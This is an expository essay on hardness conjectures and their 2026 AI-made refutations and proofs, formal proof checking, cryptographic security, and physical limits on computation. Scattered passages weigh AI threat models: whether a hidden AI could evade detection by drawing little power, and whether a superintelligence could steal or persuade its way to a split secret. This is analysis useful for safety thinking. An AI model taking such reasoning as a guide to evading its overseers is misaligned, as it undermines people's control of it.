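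Von Neumann's steps were valid but many people drew a false conclusion from them, whereas the classification reached a true conclusion despite some invalid steps. The classification probably survived because so many mathematicians had used it and would have noticed if its consequences had clashed with other results. A new theorem hasn't been tested by that kind of use, so an error in its proof is more worrying.

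Computer checking removes most of the risk of a faulty step, but it does not verify that the formal statement means what people think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematician's blog, gives a simple example. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. In Lean, the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the theorem is false if it is stated for all natural numbers. Lean accepts this false version as a well-formed statement, although it can have no correct proof.

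This mistake is easy to spot, but others may not be. Axiom's statement of the classification depends on around 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library, including definitions of all the sporadic groups. *Xena*'s author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. According to *Xena*, by far the best evidence that they are right is that the proof works. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of computer-checked research, similarly warns that people still need to verify whether its formal statements match the original ones.

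Sometimes the formal statement is correct but is not the result readers care about. OpenAI released a large set of new theorems in October 2026, and 290 of them came with Lean code. In about 38 cases, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but readers could easily have assumed that a paper's checked code covered its main result.

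A checked proof can also rely on extra assumptions. Rute (2025) warns that each added axiom makes a proof much harder to trust, and that contradictory conditions placed before a theorem can make a worthless proof look convincing. Lean can list the axioms a proof uses. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that its proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms and has no gaps.

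Finally, the checker is a program and can have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that let Lean accept a bogus, few-line proof of Fermat's theorem. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have fixed it. Checking an important proof with a second, independently written checker greatly reduces this risk.

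A proof checker would not have caught the problem with von Neumann's theorem. A correct translation into Lean would have passed, with the assumption about averages listed among the others. Someone who understood the physics had to ask whether that assumption holds for hidden variables.

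## Conjectured limits on computation and the results of 2026

Many of the best-known limits on computing are unproven. Computer scientists believe in them mainly because people have looked for faster methods for decades without finding any. In 2026 AI systems refuted several of these limits and proved others.

### Why hardness is usually a conjecture

Suppose the host of a party has n possible guests and a list of conditions, each naming at most three of them, such as "Ann comes, or Bob comes, or Carol stays away". 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether any guest list meets every condition. In the usual terms, each guest is a variable that can be true or false, each condition is a clause, and the list of conditions is a formula. Exhaustive search tries all 2ⁿ guest lists. The fastest method listed in *Exponential Time Hypothesis* (Gaspers, 2019) takes about 1.307ⁿ steps.

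Computer scientists judge a method by its running time, meaning how the number of steps grows with n. At a billion steps a second, a computer would need these times:

| Number of steps | n = 50 | n = 100 | n = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| n³ | 0.1 milliseconds | 1 millisecond | 8 milliseconds |
| 1.307ⁿ | 0.7 milliseconds | 7 minutes | 6 million years |
| 2ⁿ | 13 days | 40 trillion years | 5 × 10⁴³ years |

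A yes-or-no problem belongs to the class P if some program solves it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n³. It belongs to NP if a program can check a proposed solution that quickly. 3-SAT is in NP, because comparing one guest list with the conditions takes little time. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives another example in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. Checking that 300 Facebook users are all friends with each other is easy, but nobody knows how to find such a group much faster than by trying every group of 300.

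The P versus NP problem is whether every problem in NP is also in P. 3-SAT is one of tens of thousands of known NP-complete problems, so any problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. A polynomial-time program for 3-SAT would therefore give one for every problem in NP.

Proving that a problem is hard means ruling out every fast program for it, including those nobody has thought of. Researchers can rarely do this, so they prove conditional bounds. They show that a fast program for some new problem could be used to solve 3-SAT quickly, and conclude that the new problem is hard if 3-SAT is. Carnot argued in the same way when he showed that an engine more efficient than a reversible one would make perpetual motion possible. Measurements later confirmed his premise that perpetual motion is impossible, but nobody has proved that 3-SAT is hard.

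In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Gasarch published a note from two years earlier on why he believed several such conjectures. He had two reasons for believing P ≠ NP besides his own opinion. Many people had failed to find a fast program for any NP-complete problem, which he described as "not mathematical evidence", and a fast program for one would give fast programs for every problem in NP. For the more precise conjectures, he had little more than failed attempts and his opinion.

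Failed attempts are stronger evidence for P ≠ NP than for the impossibility of perpetual motion because they are more varied. Inventors of overbalanced wheels mostly rebuilt one design, whereas NP-complete problems come from scheduling, map colouring, route planning and many other fields, and people in each field had their own reasons to look for a fast method.

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

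The best methods for 3-SAT took about 2^(cn) steps, where n is the number of variables and c is a constant. Exhaustive search has c = 1. A 1985 method, which Cook (2026) describes in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, lowered c to about 0.69, and a running time of 1.307ⁿ steps corresponds to c = 0.39. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi conjectured that there is some positive value of c that no algorithm can beat. This is the Exponential Time Hypothesis, or ETH. A stronger version, SETH, holds that the best possible c approaches 1 as clauses are allowed to contain more variables.

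People believed these conjectures partly because of what they knew about the available techniques. In *Some Improved SAT Algorithms* (2024), Vassilevska Williams and Williams told their MIT students that they needed to know these techniques to understand why people believed ETH and SETH. Fortnow wrote in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016) that nobody could be completely confident in assumptions as strong as SETH, but that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them soon.

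On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted ETH, and Anthropic released its own proof soon afterwards. The new algorithm solves 3-SAT in

2^(O(n log log n / √(log n)))

steps, multiplied by a fixed power of the formula's length. The O stands for "at most some constant times". Dividing the exponent by n leaves log log n / √(log n), times that constant, and this ratio plays the part of c. It shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the algorithm eventually beats 2^(cn) for every positive c. The decline is very slow. With logarithms to base 2, and leaving out the constant, the ratio is 0.75 when n is 2⁶⁴, 0.31 when n is 2¹⁰²⁴ and 0.06 when n is 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶.

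Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that the algorithm also counts solutions and works when each condition names up to k guests, for any fixed k. SETH is therefore also false. OpenAI's Lean version proves a slightly weaker bound on the running time, which is still enough to refute ETH. Anthropic's proof has a Lean version too, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026). Impagliazzo and Paturi agreed to study OpenAI's proof with a third theorist, Ryan Williams.

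Within days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali each produced a simpler proof by accepting a slower algorithm. Kintali's version splits the formula into sparser ones, limits how often each variable appears, and then uses algebra. For any ε > 0, it gives an algorithm that takes about 2^(εn) steps, which is enough to refute ETH. In November, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an elementary, self-contained 18-page proof, which Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. Mazor and Pass used ChatGPT extensively but said that the main ideas were their own.

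A short, elementary refutation was therefore available throughout the 27 years that people believed ETH, so their failure to find it was weaker evidence for the hypothesis than it had seemed.

### A false limit with no practical effect

The refutation did not help anyone solve a real 3-SAT problem, because OpenAI's algorithm just tries every possibility on any formula that a computer could store. The day after OpenAI's announcement, Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, used the settings in OpenAI's paper to calculate how large a formula has to be before the algorithm does anything else. The threshold is 2^(10¹⁰) variables for the algorithm in the main text. For the faster one in an appendix, it is 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. The observable universe contains roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms.

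Practical programs for solving such problems already do far better than exhaustive search on most formulas that people care about. They learn from each dead end and avoid repeating it. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the new algorithm will ever beat them.

Even if ETH had been true, it would not have set a useful limit on AI capability. It stated only that c has some positive minimum, which could have been one millionth. A formula with ten million variables would then have needed only about 2¹⁰ (roughly 1,000) steps, multiplied by a power of its length. ETH also concerned only the hardest formulas of each size, and an AI planning a delivery route or looking for a bug may never encounter one. Setting a limit for a particular size requires a bound with specific constants, which few results in this field provide.

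### The results that depended on it

Hundreds of papers, perhaps thousands, had used ETH to prove conditional bounds. One bound concerns cliques, groups whose members are all connected to each other, like the 300 Facebook friends. Checking every group of k people among n takes about nᵏ steps, and ETH implied that no algorithm could make the exponent grow much more slowly than k. This bound has lost its support but may still be true. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, describes Szeider's hypothesis about a special kind of clique problem, which implies the bound without ETH.

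At least one of the conditional results reached a false conclusion. In Cluster Editing, the task is to add or remove at most k links in a network to turn it into separate cliques. Cao and Chen conjectured that the running time need not grow exponentially with k. Others soon refuted the conjecture on the assumption that ETH was true. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) now proves that Cao and Chen were right. The refutation was a valid proof, but its premise, ETH, was false.

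The new algorithm does not speed up the solution of every hard problem. For example, it does not improve on existing algorithms for the travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest tour of n cities. Translating that problem into a 3-SAT formula produces so many variables that the saving disappears.

Most of the bounds also survive in a slightly weaker form. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) replaces ETH with the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Stearns and Hunt proposed in 1990. This hypothesis rules out running times such as 2^(n^0.99). The new algorithm beats 2^(cn) but is still slower than 2^(n^0.99) on large inputs. One example of a weakened bound is for the problem of finding a round trip that visits every junction once on a map whose roads never cross. ETH ruled out any exponent that grows more slowly than √n, or n^0.5, and the Satisfiability Hypothesis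 still rules out n^0.49.

This assumption is safer because it is weaker, but the evidence for it is of the same kind as before. Brunner and colleagues discuss which even weaker hypotheses could replace it if it is false.

### Two more refutations, and a belief that discouraged searching

Two other conjectured limits had been disproved earlier in October. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three of n integers add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps, and most researchers believed that no method could lower the exponent. They believed the same about the n³ steps used to find the shortest routes between all pairs of n places (APSP). *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Williams, 2026) presents methods that take n^1.9992 and n^2.9995 steps, based on a proof by an Anthropic model. If the new 3SUM method's overheads were no greater than the old method's, it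 would save about 1.6 percent of the steps for a billion numbers and half of them for 2¹²⁵⁰ numbers.

Researchers had come close to this result a few years earlier. They tried essentially the same approach with different algebraic formulas and set it aside when those did not work. Their failed attempt would have counted as further evidence for the conjecture.

A geometric conjecture shows another way a record of failures can mislead. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a square grid with well-chosen spacing give slightly more than n pairs, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. He thought the maximum was n^(1+x), where x shrinks to zero as n grows. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved this with arrangements in which x stays above a fixed positive number as n grows.

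The problem was serious. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* reports that the best upper limit on the number of pairs had not improved since 1984, and that the mathematician Timothy Gowers would have accepted the result for a leading journal without hesitation. But the model used existing tools from a distant field. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, Melanie Matchett Wood, a mathematician at Harvard, says that people probably made less progress because they believed the conjecture was true.

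A reputation for difficulty can have a similar effect. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Scientific American that experts and students may spend less time on a problem once it is known to be hard. He expects AI to keep finding easy solutions to supposedly hard problems.

### Where AI proved that problems are hard

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. In a unique game, each variable takes one of several colours, and each rule links two variables so that the colour of one fixes the colour of the other. Deciding whether all the rules can hold together is easy, because choosing one colour determines the colour of everything linked to it. Khot conjectured that when the rules cannot all hold, even roughly estimating how many can is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as 3-SAT. With enough colours,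 for example, no fast program could reliably distinguish games in which 99 percent of the rules can hold from games in which at most 1 percent can, unless P = NP.

Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, explains that many results about approximate solutions depend on the conjecture. One example is the problem of dividing a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. An algorithm from the 1990s always achieves at least 87.8 percent of the best possible number. Now that the conjecture is a theorem, guaranteeing any higher percentage is NP-hard. This bound rests on one fewer conjecture than before, but it is still conditional because it leaves open whether NP-hard problems can be solved efficiently.

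On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI went further and each proved a hardness result that needs no unproved assumption. It concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger grids, both are sums of products that take one number from each row and column, and a 20-by-20 grid has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such products. The minus signs in the determinant allow a shortcut that needs only about n³ steps for an n-by-n grid. In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, which specialists write as VP ≠ VNP.

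Anthropic's proof shows that any method built from additions and multiplications needs at least about

2^((log n)^(4/3)) = n^((log n)^(1/3))

operations, leaving out a constant in the exponent. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives OpenAI's bound as slightly lower. The exponent of n keeps growing as n grows, so no fixed power of n is enough. But it grows very slowly. For a grid with 1,000 rows it is only about 2, and it reaches 10 when the grid has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rows. The best known method takes about 2ⁿ steps. There is an enormous gap between the proved limit and current practice, and someone could still find a much faster way to calculate permanents of any size that people use.

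The result does not settle P versus NP, because ordinary programs can do more than add and multiply. They can also inspect a number's digits and decide what to do next. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) notes that the algebraic methods in the theorem could be much weaker than ordinary ones, and that the proof offers no technique for handling non-algebraic methods.

As of early December 2026, P versus NP was still open. Aaronson had lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97 to 95 percent after the refutation of ETH and raised it to 96 after the proof about permanents. Fortnow also believes that P ≠ NP and does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". A reader of Computational Complexity objected that people have solved many problems after centuries of effort, and that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematical research in months.

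Some recent forecasts underestimated how quickly mathematics would progress. In Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), Gasarch recalls thinking in January 2026 that a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture was 10 to 20 years away, but it took less than one. Fortnow admits that in 2022 he failed to imagine AI models finding proofs within five years.

### What the successes leave out

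Gasarch had believed four of these conjectures (ETH, Unique Games and the two about 3SUM and shortest routes), and he scores himself one out of four. The published results don't show what share of all hardness conjectures are false, because AI companies publish what their models solve and outsiders seldom hear how many attempts failed. The well-known cases of experts' mistaken denials likewise don't show how often such denials are wrong.

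Refuting a hardness conjecture is also often easier than proving it, because a refutation needs only one algorithm, while a proof has to rule out all of them. The conjectures settled first are therefore likely to be the false ones, and those still open may include many true ones that are very difficult to prove. The results of 2026 are good evidence that a conjecture can be refuted suddenly after decades of agreement, but poor evidence of how likely any particular conjecture is to be refuted next.

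### How much hardness limits a capable AI

The writer Ramez Naam used the hardness of computing to argue that AI will not improve itself explosively. Suppose that designing a mind of intelligence N takes N² units of work. An AI twice as capable as the team that built it can do twice the work, so it can design a mind only √2, or about 1.4, times the team's level. That is about 70 percent of the AI's own intelligence, so it could not even design its equal.

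Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* sets out the general form of this argument and disputes most of its steps. The argument is that important tasks are so hard that even the best agent can solve only slightly larger cases than its rivals, and so gains only slightly more. Gwern replies that the theorems used to show that these tasks are hard usually concern exact answers to the worst cases, while in practice an approximation is often good enough. For example, finding the shortest tour of many cities is NP-hard, but by 2007 researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474 percent of the shortest possible length.

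An agent can also change the task, as when a warehouse robot that sees badly follows barcodes on the floor. The theorems leave out constant factors and the amount of hardware, so two agents that face the same limit may still differ a thousandfold in speed. Gwern adds that a small advantage on each task can have large effects when it decides a contest or compounds over time. He quotes Aaronson's remark that robots could defeat humanity without solving every NP problem quickly, as long as their imperfect methods were better than ours.

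Fortnow reaches a similar conclusion from recent experience. He thinks AI is already leading to a world he calls Optiland, which has most of the benefits people once expected from P = NP. He finds it increasingly hard to name a practical problem, other than codebreaking, that still needs P = NP. He also points out that a proof either way might change little. If P = NP, the algorithm could be too slow to use, and if P ≠ NP, existing programs could still handle the cases that matter.

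The best objection to Gwern is that his own examples can suggest a powerful AI would have little advantage over people. If people already have a tour within 0.0474 percent of the best, a superintelligence could shorten it by less than one part in 2,000. Good approximations make the theoretical limit matter less, but they also leave less room to improve on human performance. To show that a superintelligence would have a large advantage, Gwern needs tasks on which people are still far from the best achievable result and better methods would help. Designing drugs and finding flaws in software are plausible examples, but we cannot tell from complexity theory how much room for improvement they leave.

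Gwern is still right that Naam's argument fails as a general limit, because it assumes how fast the difficulty of designing minds grows, and no theorem establishes that rate. Computational complexity theory is a better guide where an opponent chooses hard cases and an approximate answer is worthless. Codebreaking is an example, since an almost correct key usually recovers nothing.

### Assumed and unconditional security

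Most encryption relies on problems that are assumed, but not proved, to be hard. Some systems would fail if anyone found a fast way to factor large numbers, and others if anyone found a shortcut through a particular scrambling procedure. Even a proof that P ≠ NP would not prove these systems secure, because it would show only that some cases of NP-complete problems are hard. Factoring is probably not NP-complete, and a cipher needs almost every randomly chosen key to be hard to find.

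The refutation of ETH did not break any ciphers, because the new algorithm does an exhaustive search at the sizes ciphers use. But AI systems also found weaknesses in cryptographic schemes in 2026, and such weaknesses can matter immediately. If the best attack on a cipher takes 2¹²⁸ steps, a computer doing a trillion steps a second needs about 10¹⁹ years to complete it. An attack that takes 2⁶⁴ steps would cut that to seven months.

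Defenders should therefore treat the strength of a cipher as an estimate that may drop without warning, especially when the attacker could be a better mathematician than anyone who has tested it. They can encrypt data twice with ciphers that rest on different assumptions, so that an attacker has to break both. They can also design systems so that a broken cipher is easy to replace. Neither measure protects messages that an attacker has already copied and can store until someone finds a way to decrypt them.

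Some security does not depend on computational hardness. Suppose the message is the four-digit code 7305 and the key is 4821, chosen at random. The sender adds them digit by digit without carrying and transmits 1126. Someone who intercepts 1126 can try all 10,000 keys, but this produces all 10,000 possible codes, each once, and nothing marks the right one. The attacker has learned nothing about the code, and more computing power or intelligence cannot change that. Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that this method, the one-time pad, is perfectly secret. He also proved that any method with this property needs a key at least as long as the message.

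The proof assumes that the key is random, secret, and never reused. In the 1940s, Soviet agencies issued some pages of key twice, which allowed American codebreakers to read some of their messages. Long keys are awkward to deliver, so few people use one-time pads for everyday traffic.

The same arithmetic can split a secret between two people. If one guard holds 4821 and another holds 1126, neither can learn anything about the code 7305 from their own number, but together they can recover it. A superintelligence with one of the numbers could not calculate the other, and would have to steal it or persuade the other guard to hand it over.

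Real attackers often take such routes. Gwern lists methods the US National Security Agency has used, including intercepting computers in the post to plant hardware in them, tapping fibre-optic cables between data centres, and putting weaknesses into trusted software. He concludes that the difficulty of factoring is often among the least important influences on a system's security. A one-time pad would not stop an attacker who had tampered with the computer on which someone typed the message.

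## Physical limits on computation and how much room they leave

Complexity theory counts the steps in a computation, whatever machine performs them. Physics limits how fast any machine can take those steps and how much it can store, and sets a minimum on the heat it must give off. These limits are numerical, so we can calculate what they rule out.

### Signals, energy and memory

Special relativity, one of the best-tested theories in physics, implies that no signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300,000 kilometres a second. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu point out in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) that light covers only 16 centimetres in one clock cycle of Nvidia's H100, an AI chip. Two data centres on opposite sides of the Earth are 12,700 kilometres apart in a straight line, so a message between them takes at least 42 milliseconds, or about 78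 million of those cycles. An AI spread over both sites can't combine information from them any faster. This limit gives people little protection, because human reactions take about 200 milliseconds and each site could run its own copy of the AI.

Energy limits how fast a physical system can change. Margolus and Levitin proved in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* that a system with average energy E takes at least h/4E to reach a state that a measurement can reliably distinguish from its starting state. Planck's constant, h, is 6.6 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds.

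The proof is short. In quantum mechanics, a state is a combination of parts with definite energies, and each part oscillates at a rate proportional to its energy. After a time t, the overlap between the new state and the old one is

S(t) = Σ pₙ e^(−2πiEₙt/h)

where pₙ is the share of the state that has energy Eₙ. A measurement can reliably tell the two states apart only if S is zero. For any x of zero or more, cos x is at least 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). Applying this to every term gives

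Re S ≥ 1 − 4Et/h + (2/π) Im S

When S is zero, its real and imaginary parts are both zero, so t must be at least h/4E.

A system that runs through a long series of different states can change state at only half that rate, or 2E/h times a second, so each extra joule adds at most 3 × 10³³ changes a second. The theorem assumes that the system is isolated and that E is its energy above the lowest level it can have. According to *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025), photosynthesis can reach the limit, but electronic computers and most biological information processing are far slower.

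The theorem alone does not limit calculations per second, though many physicists have treated it as if it did. Like von Neumann's theorem, it has a sound proof but covers less than people thought. Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, showed that it sets no such limit by designing a quantum computer whose internal clock is spread over a great many steps at once. The computer can work through any number of logical operations while passing through only about three distinguishable states, so a given energy does not set a maximum number of operations per second. Deriving a limit requires further assumptions about how tightly a machine can pack information and how fast signals can cross it. *Quantum speed limits* (2017), a review of the field, accepts Jordan's point.

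The best-known limit on memory is the Bekenstein bound. An object with total energy E that fits inside a sphere of radius R can hold at most

2πRE / (ħc ln 2)

bits, where ħ is h/2π and c is the speed of light. For a kilogram of matter in a one-litre sphere, this comes to about 1.6 × 10⁴² bits.

The physicist Jacob Bekenstein explains in *How does the entropy/information bound work?* that he reached the bound in 1981 by imagining an object dropped into a black hole with as little energy as possible. The object's entropy can no longer be observed from outside, but the black hole grows and its entropy rises. If the object held more information than the bound allows, the total entropy would fall, contrary to the second law. The bound applies only to complete, isolated objects whose own gravity is weak.

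The Bekenstein bound has less support than the second law itself. *The Bekenstein Bound* (2018) describes it as a conjecture whose truth depends on how one defines the radius, energy and entropy. For example, if enormously many kinds of particle behaved identically, a box could store information in the choice of kind without using any more energy. The bound also requires both size and energy to be limited. *Complexity, action, and black holes* (2015) notes that a fixed amount of energy can store unlimited information if it can spread over unlimited space.

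### A one-kilogram computer

In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated the maximum speed and memory of a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. By E = mc², its mass is equivalent to 9 × 10¹⁶ joules. Lloyd used the faster of the two rates above, 4E/h, and got 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. To estimate the memory, he treated the computer as a box of light with the same energy, which could hold about 2 × 10³¹ bits, far below the Bekenstein bound.

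Lloyd assumed that the designer could turn all the matter into energy and still control it completely. The computer's memory, which he compares to a thermonuclear explosion, would be hotter than 500 million degrees. To correct errors, even if there were fewer than one in 10¹⁰ operations, the computer would have to take in and give off 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun produces.

He also estimated how fast a computer made of ordinary matter could be. A kilogram contains about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei. If each stored one bit and changed it 10¹⁵ times a second, the computer would do 10⁴⁰ operations a second. Nvidia's Rubin chip does 5 × 10¹⁶ operations a second on four-bit numbers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026). If anyone could build such a computer, it could therefore be about 10²³ times faster than one of today's best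 AI chips, so this limit is too high to be useful in a threat model.

### The cost of erasing, for brains and chips

Landauer's principle gives a much lower limit. Erasing a bit at 300 K releases at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. At that power a device can erase at most

20 / (2.9 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹

bits a second.

Comparing this with the brain requires an estimate of how many operations a brain performs, and estimates vary widely. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which its publishers call a rough research note, uses 10²⁴ operations for everything a person learns in a lifetime. Spread over 30 years, that is about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Forethought also estimates that an operation on eight-bit numbers erases about 10 bits, because two numbers go in, one comes out, and the intermediate steps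 lose a little more. On these figures, a brain would need to erase 10¹⁶ bits a second, and Landauer's principle would allow about 700,000 times as many.

Chips have a similar amount of room to improve. According to Nvidia figures reported by ServeTheHome, a 100-megawatt data centre full of Rubin chips does 2 × 10²¹ four-bit operations a second, or 2 × 10¹³ per joule. If each operation erases five bits, Landauer's limit is about 7 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, which is 3.5 million times higher.

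Ordinary chips could not be that efficient. They use a design called CMOS, which wastes most of the electrical energy stored in a transistor each time it switches. Ho and colleagues estimated the maximum efficiency of this design. Storing a bit reliably takes ten to a hundred times Landauer's minimum energy, and even a very simple multiplier has to switch at least 30 transistors for each operation. From these two constraints alone, they estimated a limit of around 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per joule. Including the energy needed to charge the wires between transistors and the energy lost to leakage lowered their final estimate to 4.7 × 10¹⁵, about 235 times what the Rubin data centre achieves.

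The last column of this table gives the power needed to match that data centre's 2 × 10²¹ operations a second:

| Device or limit | Operations per joule | Power needed |
|---|---|---|
| Rubin data centre | 2 × 10¹³ | 100 megawatts |
| Human brain, at 10¹⁵ operations a second | 5 × 10¹³ | 40 megawatts |
| Best possible CMOS chips | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ | 430 kilowatts |
| Landauer's limit, at five erasures per operation | 7 × 10¹⁹ | 29 watts |

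Whether defenders could find a hidden AI by its electricity use depends on how much power it draws. A site that draws 100 megawatts is hard to hide, but many large buildings use 430 kilowatts, and 29 watts would run a few light bulbs. The assumption that a powerful AI needs a conspicuous power supply therefore rests on the limits of current technology, and it should be stated with a date.

### Reversible computing

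Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing information but not for computing with it. An AND gate, a basic component of chips, outputs 1 if both its inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. An output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs, so the gate has lost information and must release heat. A Toffoli gate avoids this by keeping both inputs and flipping a third bit only if both are 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up holding the AND gate's output. Applying the gate again restores the original three bits, so no information is lost.

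As Lloyd recounts, Bennett showed in 1973 that reversible steps like this can carry out any computation. The machine keeps all its intermediate results, copies out the answer, and then runs backwards to return its memory to the starting state without erasing anything. The limit of 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second therefore doesn't cap how much computation a 20-watt machine could do, provided it rarely erases information.

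Reversible computers also need extra memory for intermediate results and extra time to run backwards, and they must still erase bits to correct errors. Norton argues that every molecular-scale step needs some increase in entropy to drive it forwards, which would apply to reversible steps too. According to Lloyd, engineers have built reversible circuits that waste considerably less energy than ordinary ones, and *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) describes reversible computation as the only way round Landauer's limit. Landauer's principle does not settle whether reversible computation will ever be practical on a large scale, which is an engineering question.

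### Stiefel and Coggan on energy

Several writers have nevertheless argued from physics that AI has a low ceiling. Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, calculated the power a superintelligence would need as

brain power × f × G × s

where f is how many times more energy a computer uses than a brain for the same work, G is the number of people the AI has to match, and s is how far it has to surpass them. They took 12 watts for a brain and set f at 2.7 × 10¹³, G at 8 billion and s at 3, because a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. The result is 7.8 × 10²⁴ watts, about 2 percent of the Sun's output. Surpassing a single person by the same factor would take 9.7 × 10¹⁴ watts, roughly 800 times the generating capacity of the United States.

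Almost everything depends on f. Stiefel and Coggan got it from the Blue Brain Project, which simulated part of a mouse's brain in great biological detail. Simulating 10 million neurons took 270 kilowatts, so a human brain with 10,000 times as many would take 2.7 gigawatts. They then multiplied by 30,000, because the computer needed more than eight hours to simulate one second. (They also made an arithmetical slip. Dividing 2.7 gigawatts by 12 watts gives 2.25 × 10⁸, not their 9 × 10⁸, so f should be about four times smaller.)

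This measures the computation needed to imitate a brain's biology, which can be vastly more than the computation needed to do what the brain does. No supercomputer could simulate every atom in a pocket calculator, but adding two numbers takes very little computation. Stiefel and Coggan anticipate this objection. They agree that an AI need not copy a brain's structure, but insist that it must do the same amount of computation and that clever programming cannot reduce that amount. That premise is a conjecture about intelligence, and none of the four numbers in their equation comes from a law of physics.

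The calculation gives very different results with other figures. If a brain does 10¹⁵ operations a second, Rubin chips need about 50 watts to do as many. Surpassing one person threefold would then take 150 watts, and surpassing everyone alive by the same factor would take 1.2 × 10¹² watts, about the generating capacity of the United States. Genewein and colleagues require a superintelligence only to outperform tens of thousands of experts in a tenth of the time. Matching 50,000 experts at ten times human speed would take 25 megawatts, a quarter of the power of one large data centre. These figures are not forecasts either, since nobody knows whether equal numbers of operations give equal ability, and moving data in and out of memory would take more power. But they show that the equation can give almost any answer, depending on the figures used.

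Experience with AI also counts against Stiefel and Coggan's original figures, which put the power needed to match one person at more than 3 × 10¹⁴ watts. AI systems running in today's data centres have refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and Genewein and colleagues mention the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. Stiefel and Coggan discount successes in limited domains, but that reply weakens as AI succeeds in more domains. They claim only that present-day semiconductor technology cannot achieve superintelligence, not that it is impossible in principle.

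### Cannell on the efficiency of the brain

Jacob Cannell made a more careful argument in *Brain Efficiency*, an essay that started a long debate on the forum LessWrong. He was replying to Yudkowsky, who had estimated that the brain is about a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit allows. Cannell calculated that the brain is within a factor of about ten of the limit for a device of its size. If so, an AI that matched the brain's efficiency would have little room left to improve its hardware quickly.

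His estimate is so much lower than Yudkowsky's because he added three energy requirements to Landauer's minimum. A bit that must survive random jostling needs about 1 electronvolt of energy, roughly 50 times the minimum. Synapses, the connections between neurons, multiply signals by letting charged particles through, and he thought they need a great many to do this precisely. Finally, he treated a wire as a row of tiny tiles, each of which must use energy to pass a bit to the next.

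*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply by the pseudonymous DaemonicSigil, argues that thermodynamics requires none of this energy use. A machine can use 1 electronvolt to hold a bit securely and recover most of that energy when it erases the bit. It can also multiply digitally, and the minimum energy for multiplying eight-bit numbers is less than 0.32 electronvolts, compared with Cannell's figure of about 6,000. Moving a bit does not erase it, and a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

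Cannell answered that he had always meant conventional, irreversible computers, and agreed that he should say so more consistently. With that qualification, his claim is much narrower, because it rules out only better versions of the kind of computer people know how to build.

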